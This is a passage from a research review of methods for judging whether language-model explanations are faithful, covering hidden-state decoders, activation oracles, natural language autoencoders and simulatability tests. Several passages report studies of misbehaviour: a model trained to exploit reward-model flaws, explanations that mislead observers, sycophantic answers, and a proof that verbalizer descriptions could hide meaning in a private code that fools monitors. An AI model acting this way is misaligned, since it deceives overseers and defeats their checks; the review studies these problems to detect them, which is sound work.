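The breakdown suggests that steering mostly corrected factual errors in the explanations. Among correct answers, steering made the explanation faithful by NeuroFaith's measure 40% to 58% of the time when the explanation was wrong about the intermediate step but the right answer to that step was in the decoded hidden states. When the explanation already named the right person but Patchscopes hadn't found that person in the hidden states, steering worked at most 2% of the time. In those cases, the model may have reached its answer by a shortcut, which a faithful explanation would have to include.

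### When the hidden-state test is wrong

A low NeuroFaith score can mean that the explanation is unfaithful or that the test failed. On the two-step questions, Patchscopes found the right intermediate person or thing in only 48% to 65% of the cases where the model answered correctly. In the rest, the models may have used shortcuts, or Patchscopes may have missed an intermediate person or thing that was in the hidden states. In classification, the concept direction may contain other concepts, or the model may have stored the same information elsewhere.

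Some simple arithmetic shows how much such errors matter. Let $f$ be the true share of named concepts that influence the label. Suppose the test recognizes a share $t$ of those that do and wrongly accepts a share $e$ of those that don't. The expected score is

$$F = t f + e(1-f)$$

Suppose 80% of one model's stated reasons are real, but the concept directions work poorly in that model, with $t = 0.6$ and $e = 0.3$. It scores 54%. A second model has only 50% real reasons, but $t = 0.95$ and $e = 0.5$, so it scores about 73% despite being less faithful. Errors of this kind could explain some of the wide differences between the Gemma models.

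Agreement between a stated reason and a hidden-state test is also weaker evidence than it seems, because both can be wrong in the same way. Since companies and business go together, a model may give "companies" as its reason for labeling an article "business", and a direction built from articles about companies may also encode the label "business". The stated reason and the test would then agree even if companies had no effect on the model's choice of label.

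*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) requires every explanation to predict the effects of interventions to within a stated tolerance. The paper argues that probes, SAEs, gradients and chains of thought all fail this test. Under this standard, one would test both the model's stated reason and the concept direction against the same interventions, rather than use either to judge whether the other is correct.

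Faithfulness tests can also be checked on models whose reasons are known. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) gave two copies of a model different false facts, for example that Rihanna is a researcher or that she is a lawyer. Both copies should say that she isn't a singer, but for different reasons, so each copy's explanation is unfaithful for the other. A good test should score the faithful explanation higher than the unfaithful one, which random scores would do half the time.

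None of the seven tests did significantly better than chance on all four tasks with both models. The most reliable test, which paraphrases part of a chain of thought, did significantly better than chance in five of the eight combinations of task and model. On a task involving analogies between countries and their cities, CC-SHAP picked the faithful post-hoc explanation 34.5% of the time with Qwen2.5-7B and 89.8% of the time with Gemma-2 9B.

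Even these results depend on an imperfect check. Zaman and Srivastava assumed that if an edit had worked, the model should find the matching explanation more likely than the other one. On the analogy task, it did so less than half the time. The edits may have failed there. If so, the supposedly faithful explanations weren't faithful, and the CC-SHAP figures are weak evidence of how well CC-SHAP works.

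Bhan and colleagues adapted this approach to compare NeuroFaith with an attribution-agreement test and a counterfactual test. If a faithful explanation shows that a model got the first step of a question wrong, giving the model the correct first step should help it more than if the mistake came later. Across three such checks on three models, NeuroFaith did best in six of nine comparisons. Its score was negative in two of the nine, meaning that the explanations it labeled unfaithful better indicated what had gone wrong.

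All nine comparisons used the two-step questions, where NeuroFaith decodes hidden states into words. The classification version, which subtracts concept directions, has not had a comparable check. One could train a classifier to rely on a planted cue, confirm on new texts that the cue changes the label, and measure how often NeuroFaith accepts the cue and rejects other concepts. This would give estimates of $t$ and $e$ for that classifier.

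## Translating hidden states into sentences

An activation verbalizer is a language model that describes the hidden states of another model, the target, in sentences. Unlike NeuroFaith, it needs no list of concepts. Someone could ask it what is in the hidden state from which a toxicity classifier computes its label, and the answer could include something nobody had thought to test for. That answer would be as easy to read as a self-explanation and, if it really came from the hidden state, would also be based on the classifier's internals.

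### Patchscopes and LatentQA

Patchscopes, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs no training if the target and the verbalizer are the same model. The researcher runs the target on a text and saves the hidden state of one token. The verbalizer then gets a prompt with a placeholder, such as a question about which city the placeholder refers to. The researcher overwrites the placeholder's hidden state with the saved one and lets the verbalizer continue the text. If the two models differ, the researcher must first fit a map from the target's hidden-state space to the verbalizer's.

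Patchscopes relies on an ability that nobody trained the model to have. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) instead trains a verbalizer to answer questions about a target model's hidden states. Each training conversation opens with an instruction that fixes some property of the reply, such as mentioning a paradox from quantum mechanics. Another language model writes questions and answers about that property, and the verbalizer is fine-tuned to give the correct answer when it receives the hidden states and a question. It outperformed probing methods on tasks such as uncovering a hidden system prompt, and it could also steer the target model towards behaviours that the training hadn't covered.

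*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) later compared the two methods on short texts. Each method had to answer one question about a text's gist and one about a detail, using only the last token's hidden state from Llama-3.1-8B. On a scale from 0 to 1, LatentQA scored 0.48 and Patchscopes 0.03.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a LatentQA verbalizer trained on a broader mix of tasks. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) introduced the name. It added yes/no classification questions and a task of predicting the words around a saved hidden state, bringing the training set to about a million examples.

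Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, write out how the hidden states enter the oracle. The oracle's prompt contains a placeholder for each one. If $r_k$ is the oracle's own hidden state at placeholder $k$ and $h_k$ is the target's, the oracle continues with

$$\tilde r_k = r_k + s\,\lVert r_k\rVert\,\frac{h_k}{\lVert h_k\rVert}$$

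The strength $s$ is normally 1. The added vector keeps only the direction of $h_k$ and is rescaled to the length of $r_k$. This is the same operation as steering, but its purpose is to describe the added vector.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues tested their oracles on four tasks. The best oracles matched or beat other methods with access to the model's internals on all four tasks, and every kind of baseline on three. They also recovered facts that a model had learned in fine-tuning and that the text didn't mention, although the oracles had never trained on hidden states from a fine-tuned model.

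### Natural language autoencoders

Oracles learn from questions whose answers researchers already know. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this requirement by training two models together. A verbalizer turns a hidden state $h$ into a text $z$, and a reconstructor has to rebuild $h$ from $z$ alone. Training minimises the reconstruction error:

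$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\bigl\lVert h - \mathrm{reconstructor}(z)\bigr\rVert^2, \qquad z \sim \mathrm{verbalizer}(h)$$

The verbalizer and the reconstructor both start as copies of the target model. They first train on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text up to a given token. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the hidden state, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the verbalizer samples descriptions of a hidden state and gets a higher reward for those that allow a better reconstruction. A penalty keeps the verbalizer close to its starting point. Without training on the summaries first, some early runs produced garbled text even as the reconstruction improved.

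The descriptions accounted for 30% to 40% of the variance in the hidden states after the first stage, and 60% to 80% after the second. They also helped researchers find out why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions referred to a Russian-speaking user well before the reply began, which led the researchers to training examples where someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response.

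Editing a description can also test whether its content affects the output. When Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words. They rebuilt a hidden state from each version and steered the model with the difference between the two. This worked about half the time, with "mouse" and "house" as the most common new endings.

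### Answering from the text alone

A verbalizer may reconstruct the original text from the hidden states and then answer from its own knowledge. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tests this on questions from earlier evaluations of verbalizers, such as what currency a country uses. The control gave the same language model the text and the question but no hidden states. The table gives the average accuracy over six kinds of question.

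| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| LatentQA verbalizer | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |

Patchscopes did worst, even though it produced one output for each layer of the verbalizer and was scored as correct if any of them contained the right answer. Results varied by task. On Llama, the LatentQA verbalizer beat the control at naming an athlete's sport (0.84 against 0.76) but lost at naming the country a food comes from (0.45 against 0.58).

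The target and the verbalizer were copies of the same model, so either could have supplied the fact that the United States uses the dollar, and a correct answer doesn't show which one did. A second experiment confirmed that the hidden states contain enough of the text for the verbalizer to supply such facts itself. Li and colleagues trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from the hidden states of all its tokens at one layer, then gave the reconstruction to an ordinary Llama, which also averaged 0.64.

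To separate the two sources of knowledge, they fine-tuned targets on biographies of invented people. In one version, each person's country, favourite food and other attributes fitted their name. In a second, they shuffled the attributes. In a third, they made up both the names and the attributes. The LatentQA verbalizer named the right country 72% of the time in the first version, 3% in the second and never in the third. With the shuffled biographies, the verbalizers' answers matched the original attributes more often than the shuffled ones the target had learned.

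In the reverse test, the verbalizer had learned the made-up facts and the target had not, so a faithful verbalizer should have scored zero. The LatentQA verbalizer averaged 0.27 over the six attributes, compared with 0.24 when the target had learned the facts too. Lucky guesses may account for part of both scores, because each attribute had at most ten possible values, but the verbalizer gave these answers whether or not the target had learned the facts.

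The zeros in the third version are weaker evidence because they count against a verbalizer only if the hidden states it received contained the facts. In a related experiment, a linear probe recovered made-up attributes only 18% to 38% of the time, so the hidden states may have contained little that any method could recover.

### Recovering what the text leaves out

In other experiments, the oracle cannot get the answer from the text. Torrielli and colleagues used target models that had each learned to give hints about one secret word without writing it. The oracle received hidden states from a prompt such as "Hint me", which contains no clue to the word. Four oracles named the right word, out of 20 possible words, in 17% to 65% of cases.

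These results are compatible with the failures on made-up biographies. The secret words are ordinary words, such as "blue", that the oracle already represents, while the names and attributes in the biographies were new to the verbalizer. Verbalizers may therefore be able to detect which familiar concept is active in a target model but not translate something only the target has learned.

An audit by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues fits this reading. They examined a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit known flaws in reward models, which score responses during training. The model had learned about the flaws from documents describing a fictitious Oxford study. An automated investigator with a natural language autoencoder could discover this motive without access to the training data, and some of the autoencoder's descriptions named the study. But the verbalizer started as a copy of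 the same model, so its weights also contained information about the study. The hidden state may have supplied only a general idea of reward-model bias, with the verbalizer adding the details.

### Hallucination, confidence and blind spots

Descriptions written by natural language autoencoders often include false details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's theme were more often true than claims about specific details, and that claims recurring at several tokens were more reliable. Removing a true claim tended to worsen the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too inconsistent to use for checking individual claims. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training.

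A good reconstruction can't guarantee a true description. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves this with a relabelling argument. Suppose a function $\pi$ consistently swaps words in every description, so that "insult" becomes "praise" and vice versa, and the reconstructor applies the reverse swap before rebuilding the hidden state:

$$\mathrm{reconstructor}\bigl(\pi^{-1}(\pi(z))\bigr) = \mathrm{reconstructor}(z)$$

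A description written in a private code could get the same reconstruction score while giving a human reader the opposite meaning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of such codes, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French barely affected the reconstruction.

The descriptions still miss a lot of detail. Denamganaï gave a language model a true account of a conversation and up to eight rivals with one or two claims altered, and asked it to pick the true one. To allow for cues in the wording, he measured how much of the gap between a baseline and a perfect score the evidence closed:

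$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

The baseline is the score with evidence from a different conversation. The gain over this baseline was 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B with the autoencoder's descriptions, and at least 92% with the conversation itself. However, the descriptions could be matched to their source conversations much more reliably.

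Oracles have similar problems, and many of their answers are too vague to check. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) partly blame the LatentQA training questions, which encourage guessing because they often ask for details that the hidden states may not contain. They replaced these questions with ones about the next part of a model's reasoning, which are hard to answer from the earlier text but might be answerable from the model's hidden states. This and other changes, such as using several layers, raised the score on their own benchmark from 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 is chance.

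Sampling several answers and checking whether they agree is a simple way to catch guesses. On the secret-word task, single answers from an oracle were right 46.6% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues kept only cases where at least eight of ten answers agreed, 94.3% were right, but only 19.4% of cases met that threshold.

Torrielli and colleagues found that agreement among 20 answers also gave the best-calibrated confidence when the oracle answered freely. Asking the oracle to state its confidence as a number was useless. In one example, an oracle reported 100% confidence in both the correct word, "blue", and a wrong one, while confidence based on agreement was 75% and 10%. If the possible answers are known, as they are in classification, scoring each candidate directly works better still, and it more than doubled one oracle's accuracy.

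Zhao, He and colleagues propose a two-stage method that makes errors easier to trace. One model reconstructs the text from the hidden state, and another answers questions using only the reconstruction. On Llama-3.1-8B, the method's best version scored 0.62, against 0.49 for the best earlier verbalizer. This comparison may overstate the improvement, because the language model that graded the answers had also supplied the training rewards. The share of highly repetitive outputs also rose from 1.5% to 36.6% during training. More fundamentally, the method gains accuracy but can't reveal privileged information (what the target model added to the text), because it aims to reproduce the text itself.

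Training an oracle on the model it will inspect can make it worse at reporting what that model's hidden states contain. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained oracles on hidden states from target models that were each hiding a word. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original, unmodified model named the hidden word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on targets hiding other words did so 71% of the time, and oracles trained on targets hiding the same word only 35%. A probe could still find the word inside the oracle, so the oracle Represented the word but failed to output it. The effect was smaller for targets that refused to give hints. Oracles may lose accuracy this way because the word is present throughout their training and so never helps distinguish one example from another. An oracle trained only on a toxicity classifier might likewise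 learn to leave out whatever the classifier's hidden states always contain.

### Models trained to explain their own computations

A verbalizer describes what is in a hidden state, but researchers can also train a model to predict what happens when someone changes the target model's computation. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) do this by training on the results of real interventions. They keep the target model fixed and train a copy of it or another model to explain it.

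Their test closest to classification concerns which part of the input decides an answer. The target, Qwen3-8B, answers a multiple-choice question that ends with a hint such as "Hint: B". The researchers remove the hint, rerun the target and record whether the answer changes and to what. They train the explainer on these records, then have it predict the outcome for new questions. An explanation counts as an exact match only if it is right about both whether the answer changes and to what.

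| Explainer of Qwen3-8B | Exact match |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% |

The untrained model predicted a change only 8.6% of the time, although the researchers had balanced the questions so that about half of the answers changed. The trained copy also did better than Llama at predicting the effect of replacing one of Qwen's hidden states with another (64.0% against 54.1%). Li, Guo and colleagues conclude that a model has privileged access to its own computations, and that training can turn this access into accurate explanations.

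### Introspection or similarity

The advantage is real, but it doesn't require introspection. In the hint test, the explainer receives only text. A copy of Qwen can work out what Qwen would answer without the hint because it processes the question in much the same way, while Llama has to predict a model with different knowledge and tendencies. The same objection applies to findings that a model's own explanations help observers predict its answers better than other models' explanations do.

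Li, Guo and colleagues' own results support this reply. They trained several models to describe SAE features from Llama-3.1-8B, then tested them on new features and on full hidden states. The first score measures how well a description matches a reference label, and the second measures how well it predicts which tokens activate the direction. Both scores are out of 100.

| Explainer of Llama-3.1-8B | New features | Full hidden states |
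|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, untrained starting map | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, pre-aligned map | 74.1 | 33.8 |

Llama-3-8B, a close relative of the target model, explained the target as well as a copy of the target did. The 70B model needed a map between its hidden-state space and the target's, and its scores rose sharply when the researchers aligned that map in advance. The researchers suggest that the similarity of the hidden states predicts how good the explanations are. If so, the explainer needs representations similar to the target's but doesn't have to be the same model.

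In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) set a stricter standard. They argue that introspection requires both information that is not available from the input and a representation about the model's own states. The first condition alone is too weak because everything a language model does uses its hidden states. A model that classifies sentiment uses its own representation of sentiment, but nobody would call that introspection.

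They then reexamined experiments that other researchers had taken as evidence of introspection. In one, Ji-An and colleagues sorted sentences into two groups by their position along a direction in a model's hidden states. Given examples labeled by group, the model predicted the labels of new sentences well above chance. But a linear classifier given only the input embeddings, before any layer had processed them, matched or beat the model's accuracy. When the researchers built the direction from shuffled labels, so that it no longer followed the meaning of the sentences, the model did little better than if it had always guessed the more common label.

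In a second experiment, models have to detect when someone has added a concept to their hidden states, which does require information from inside the model. Singh and colleagues added a condition in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards the concept. Four open models often reported this prompting as tampering with their hidden states, even after being told to distinguish the two. The models may be detecting that something is unusual rather than that someone changed their hidden states.

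Self-explaining models are still useful, since an accurate prediction about a hint is valuable even if the model makes it by simulating itself. But an accurate prediction about a hint is no reason to trust the model's answers to questions on which nobody has trained or tested it.

### What caused the label

Barez and colleagues note that verbalizers, like probes, mainly show what a hidden state contains, not what the model uses. In the toy toxicity classifier example, a verbalizer that mentioned only the comment's slang could describe the hidden state correctly and still miss what decided the label.

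Few studies have tested verbalizers on classification, and most of those tests measure what the hidden state contains. On one classification test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' autoencoder for Opus 4.6 improved from 83% to 86% during training, but they note that a language model with the full text would probably score highly too. Bauer and colleagues tested whether an oracle could detect sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, in a model's reasoning. Its yes/no answers were no better than chance (50%) because it usually answered "No". The difference between its scores for "Yes" and "No" was much more informative, with an AUROC of 0.83. But even after further training on specific tasks, their oracles consistently failed to beat simple linear probes.

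Denamganaï comes closest to testing whether a verbalizer can explain a label. Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter after reading a hint, such as a professor's opinion. The hint changed the answer in some prompts and pointed to the answer the model would have given anyway in others. The two kinds of prompt look alike, so telling them apart requires running the model without the hint.

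A linear probe could detect from the hidden state whether the hint had caused the answer, but the autoencoder's descriptions never mentioned the hint. For Qwen, when a reader had to decide whether or not the hint had caused the answer, the descriptions closed at most 8% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. Descriptions from the logit lens and an activation oracle didn't solve the problem either.

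The comparison favours the probe, which was trained on labelled examples of exactly this distinction. The oracle was only asked to "Describe this text", and a direct question about the hint might have produced a more informative answer. Li, Guo and colleagues' results suggest that training on the causal question itself makes a large difference. For a toxicity classifier, one could delete words from many comments, record which deletions flip the label, and train a copy of the classifier to predict the outcome. Anyone able to run the classifier could then check an explanation by deleting the words it cites.

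## Which explanations help someone predict the model

People who rely on a classifier usually want to know how it will label the next text. If an explanation attributes a toxicity classifier's label to an insult, a reader can expect the label to change when the insult is removed, but not when only the slang is. A simulation test checks such expectations by having an observer, either a person or another language model, predict the classifier's outputs with and without the explanation. Because the test requires only predictions, it could directly compare explanations from hidden states with a model's stated reasons.

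### Normalized simulatability gain

In the usual version of the test, the model labels a text and explains its choice. The observer sees the text, its label and a related text, and predicts how the model will label the related text, first without the explanation and then after reading it. The model then labels the related text, which shows whether each prediction was right.

The rise in accuracy is the simulatability gain. An observer who is already right 95% of the time can gain at most 5 points, so Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

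$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

Normalized simulatability gain (NSG) is the net share of an observer's prediction errors that the explanations remove. If the observer's accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the NSG is 0.09/0.30 = 0.30. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no help, and a negative score means the explanations made predictions worse. The score is unstable when accuracy is already high. A rise from 96% to 97% gives 0.25, the same as a rise from 60% to 70%.

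Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on seven tasks, each with two possible answers. In one task, the model reads a description of an employee, including age, department, salary and overtime, and predicts whether that person will leave the company soon. Other tasks concern heart disease, income and moral dilemmas about whom a vehicle should hit. The related cases come from the same datasets and differ from the originals in at most two features, whereas *Walk the Talk* used a language model to edit one concept at a time. The researchers used 1,000 pairs of cases per task and five language models as observers.

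The table shows results for six of the models. An explanation counts as highly misleading if all five observers predict wrongly after reading it.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | Highly misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
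| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

All 18 models had positive scores, from 11.0% to 36.5%. Self-explanations did worse in *ALMANACS* (2023), which tested two older models, including Vicuna-7B, and found that neither the models' own rationales nor three other kinds of explanation improved predictions on average. The two studies used different tasks, so the improvement may not come entirely from the models.

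One of GPT-5.2's highly misleading explanations concerned a dilemma in which going straight would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and explained that it would not intervene when either choice would kill the same number of people. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve and kill the men, but someone who believed its explanation would have predicted that it would go straight again.

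The moral dilemmas had the lowest average NSG of any task, 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for predicting diabetes. Gemma 3 12B's NSG on the dilemmas was −30.4%, so observers would have predicted its answers better without its explanations. However, some wrong predictions are unavoidable because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. An observer who always predicted Qwen 3 32B's most likely answer would have reached an NSG of only 77.8%.

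### Where the gain comes from

Part of the gain comes from making observers less likely to predict a change that doesn't happen. When the model's answer stayed the same, observers without the explanation wrongly predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time, depending on the observer, compared with 12% to 20% with the explanation.

The three weaker observers benefited most. Their accuracy rose by 11 to 12 points, compared with about 5 points for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, which were more accurate to begin with. The gap is smaller after normalizing, with an NSG of roughly 33% to 36% for the weaker observers and 23% to 24% for the stronger ones. An even more accurate observer might gain less.

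An explanation could also help someone predict the model by describing how similar cases usually turn out, without revealing anything specific to the model. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer.

| Family of the explained model | NSG, own explanation | NSG, outside explanation | Difference in points |
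|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

In every model family, a model's own explanations helped more than those from another model, even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. But explanations from other models produced about nine-tenths of the gain in prediction, so most of the gain doesn't require such knowledge. The rest is statistically reliable, although a model may explain itself better simply because it processes similar cases in the same way, a possibility also raised in the dispute over introspection.

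### People gain less than LLM observers

People usually need the explanation, although language models are cheaper to use as observers. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (January 2026) tested 28 people as well as two language models. Participants saw a yes/no question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted its answer to a follow-up question. They did this first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it.

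Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. That is an NSG of about 5%, or roughly 15 more correct predictions out of 700. Accuracy improved most, by 6 points, on follow-up questions that added background facts, and fell by 2 points on questions written by GPT-3.5.

The participants' comments help explain why their confidence did not match their accuracy. Explanations helped when they gave a criterion that GPT-4 also applied to the follow-up question. In other cases, a convincing but irrelevant detail led people to abandon a correct prediction. One participant read that mail carriers have a less dangerous job than some others, and inferred that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

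The language models appeared to benefit far more than people did. Explanations raised the weaker model's accuracy by 30 to 32 points on average and the stronger model's by 15 to 16. These averages cover explanations from three models, whereas people saw only GPT-4's. The language models also seem to have been allowed not to guess, so some of the gain may come from guessing more often. On the questions that people answered, a language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guesses. Results from LLM observers are therefore weak evidence about how much an explanation helps a person.

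### Training models to give predictive reasons

If simulatability can be measured, it can also be a training target. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) start with questions that contain a cue, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours one answer. They run the model with and without the cue. A second model, the simulator, reads the cued question and the first model's chain of thought and answer, then predicts the first model's answer without the cue.

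If the simulator predicts incorrectly, the first model rewrites its reasoning to state the cue's influence. It gets up to ten attempts to write a version that leads to a correct prediction. Training then makes the successful reasoning more likely and the unsuccessful reasoning less likely.

Hase and Potts measure success with the G-mean:

$$\text{G-mean} = \sqrt{\text{share of influenced answers caught} \times \text{share of other answers cleared}}$$

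A simulator scores 0 if it always reports an influence or never reports one. On four datasets, training raised the score for gpt-oss-120b by 31 to 48 points. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the simulator detected 87% of influenced answers, up from 12%, with false alarms below 3%.

One question came from a woman who had eaten the last donut after her husband told her he was saving it. She asked whether this was morally unacceptable and hinted that she thought it wasn't. Before training, the model called the act minor and agreed with her without mentioning her opinion. After training, it reasoned that people would typically judge the act unacceptable, then said it would adjust its answer to match her view. The answer was still sycophantic, but a reader could now see why the model gave it.

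The method worked much less well on ordinary related questions, raising simulator accuracy by only about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, the improvement came from the model's answers becoming easier to predict rather than from better reasoning. Training on cues also didn't carry over to ordinary questions. The G-mean of another model, Qwen3-235B, rose from 34% to 72% for cues that argue for an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for cues that argue against one. A model can thus learn to report one kind of influence without explaining itself better in general.

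### Attributions compared with self-explanations

The closest direct comparison between measured influences and a model's own reasons is *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, June 2026). Hong and Roth had three models answer questions about Wikipedia passages and compared two kinds of explanation. For the first, they changed parts of the passage, measured which changes most affected the answer, and filled in a template naming the most important sentence or word. For the second, the models explained themselves, either step by step before answering or briefly afterwards.

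GPT-5 mini then predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage. The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to the share of predictions that exactly matched the model's answer.

| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most important sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Most important sentence and word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
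| Post-hoc explanation | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Top attribution, rewritten by GPT-4o mini | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most important word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

Chains of thought helped most with predicting the model, but an explanation's format mattered as much as its source. Naming the most important sentence helped far more than naming a word or giving a post-hoc explanation. The fluent version rewritten by GPT-4o mini added only about 2 points. Naming the three most important sentences instead of one raised the average gain from 13.8 to 16.9 points.

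Much of the benefit from chains of thought wasn't specific to the model that wrote them. Llama's reasoning added 24.0 points when the observer predicted Llama's own answers, and 18.2 on average when it predicted those of the other two models. In one example, the follow-up question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The chain of thought included the fact that the passage doesn't mention such an office, so the observer could predict that the model would decline to answer. That reasoning would be equally useful whether it came from Llama or another model.

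The ranking may not apply to classifiers, because answering questions about a passage is a different task, and a second question about that passage may have little to do with the first explanation. In the January study, where the follow-up was a variation on the original question, chains of thought and post-hoc explanations helped LLM observers about equally. The attributions also came from changing the input and rerunning the model, so the comparison didn't test explanations from hidden states.

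### Concepts from hidden states

A literature search found no study that gives observers both concept explanations from a classifier's hidden states and the same classifier's stated reasons. Two closely related studies show why this comparison would be difficult.

*ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested only concept explanations. An LLM observer first reads a description of the task and, in some conditions, a list of the concepts that matter most for each label. Each concept is shown as a few words that strongly activate it. The observer then studies example texts with the classifier's labels and predicts the classifier's labels for new texts. It gets no explanations of the new texts, because these could reveal the labels.

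Non-negative matrix factorization, which rebuilds hidden states only by adding parts together, was the best method overall for extracting concepts. Singular value decomposition scored better on several standard measures of concept quality, but its concepts were less useful to observers. Concepts that score higher on preserving a hidden state can therefore be harder to use.

A follow-up, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026), added word attributions and written rationales. All three kinds of explanation brought small average gains with three of the four observers, but the pattern reversed with the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B. The rationales appear to come from a separate model, Qwen3.5-2B, rather than from the classifiers, so they aren't self-explanations.

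The follow-up also found that observers could do well without learning anything about the classifier, which left little room for explanations to improve their scores. The classifier had mislabelled half of the test texts, so an observer who always gave the correct label would score 50%. Yet observers who saw only the task description and the names of the labels scored above 70% on several datasets. They must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes just by attempting the task themselves.

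Explanations that used very different concepts led to similar scores. For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the concept for dentists with words such as "teeth" and "Dentistry". Another used words such as "Professor" and "Faculty", and counted them as evidence against the label. Both methods led to the same average score, 0.712. Explanations helped most on a harder task, telling apart similar emotions such as anger and annoyance.

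Researchers can replace label names with "Class_0" and "Class_1" to stop observers from solving the task directly, but this creates another shortcut. If the explanation for "Class_0" is "surgeon", the observer learns what "Class_0" means and can classify the new texts without further help. Poché and colleagues tested an explanation that only named the class, and it outperformed every real concept method.

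A fair comparison of hidden-state concepts and self-explanations would need to control for these shortcuts. It could use mostly texts that the classifier gets wrong, and include an explanation that only names the label. It should also include an outside model's explanation, since Mayne and colleagues' results suggest that one could account for most of the gain.

### Feeling informed and doing better

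Finding a classifier's weaknesses is a different task from predicting its next label. SAEfarer, the tool from Kerrigan and colleagues, helps analysts search thousands of SAE features for ones linked to errors. To learn why a news classifier labels science articles as business, for example, an analyst can rank the features by how often this mistake occurs among the texts that activate them, then read those texts and look for a pattern.

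Five PhD students tried the tool for 30 minutes each and gave it an average usability score of 79 out of 100. They liked the rankings, but the short snippets on screen didn't always show whether the classifier or the dataset's own label was wrong. Some features were also hard to interpret, such as one that responded most strongly to nuclear weapons and more weakly to international conflict in general. The rankings show only correlations. The pilot didn't test whether the students correctly identified the causes of errors or could fix them.

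Ratings of helpfulness don't show whether an explanation helps someone predict the model. LACOAT's annotators, for example, said that its concepts usually helped them understand a prediction, but nobody asked them to predict the model's output for another input. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, measured 128 people's feeling of understanding. Participants saw charts explaining models that predicted outcomes such as credit risk and product defects, with and without text written by GPT-5.6 Sol.

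With the text, agreement with the statement "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, and trust in the model's prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. People who rarely used explanation tools gained most. A statistical analysis linked nearly all of the increase in trust to the increase in perceived understanding, but it can't show that one caused the other.

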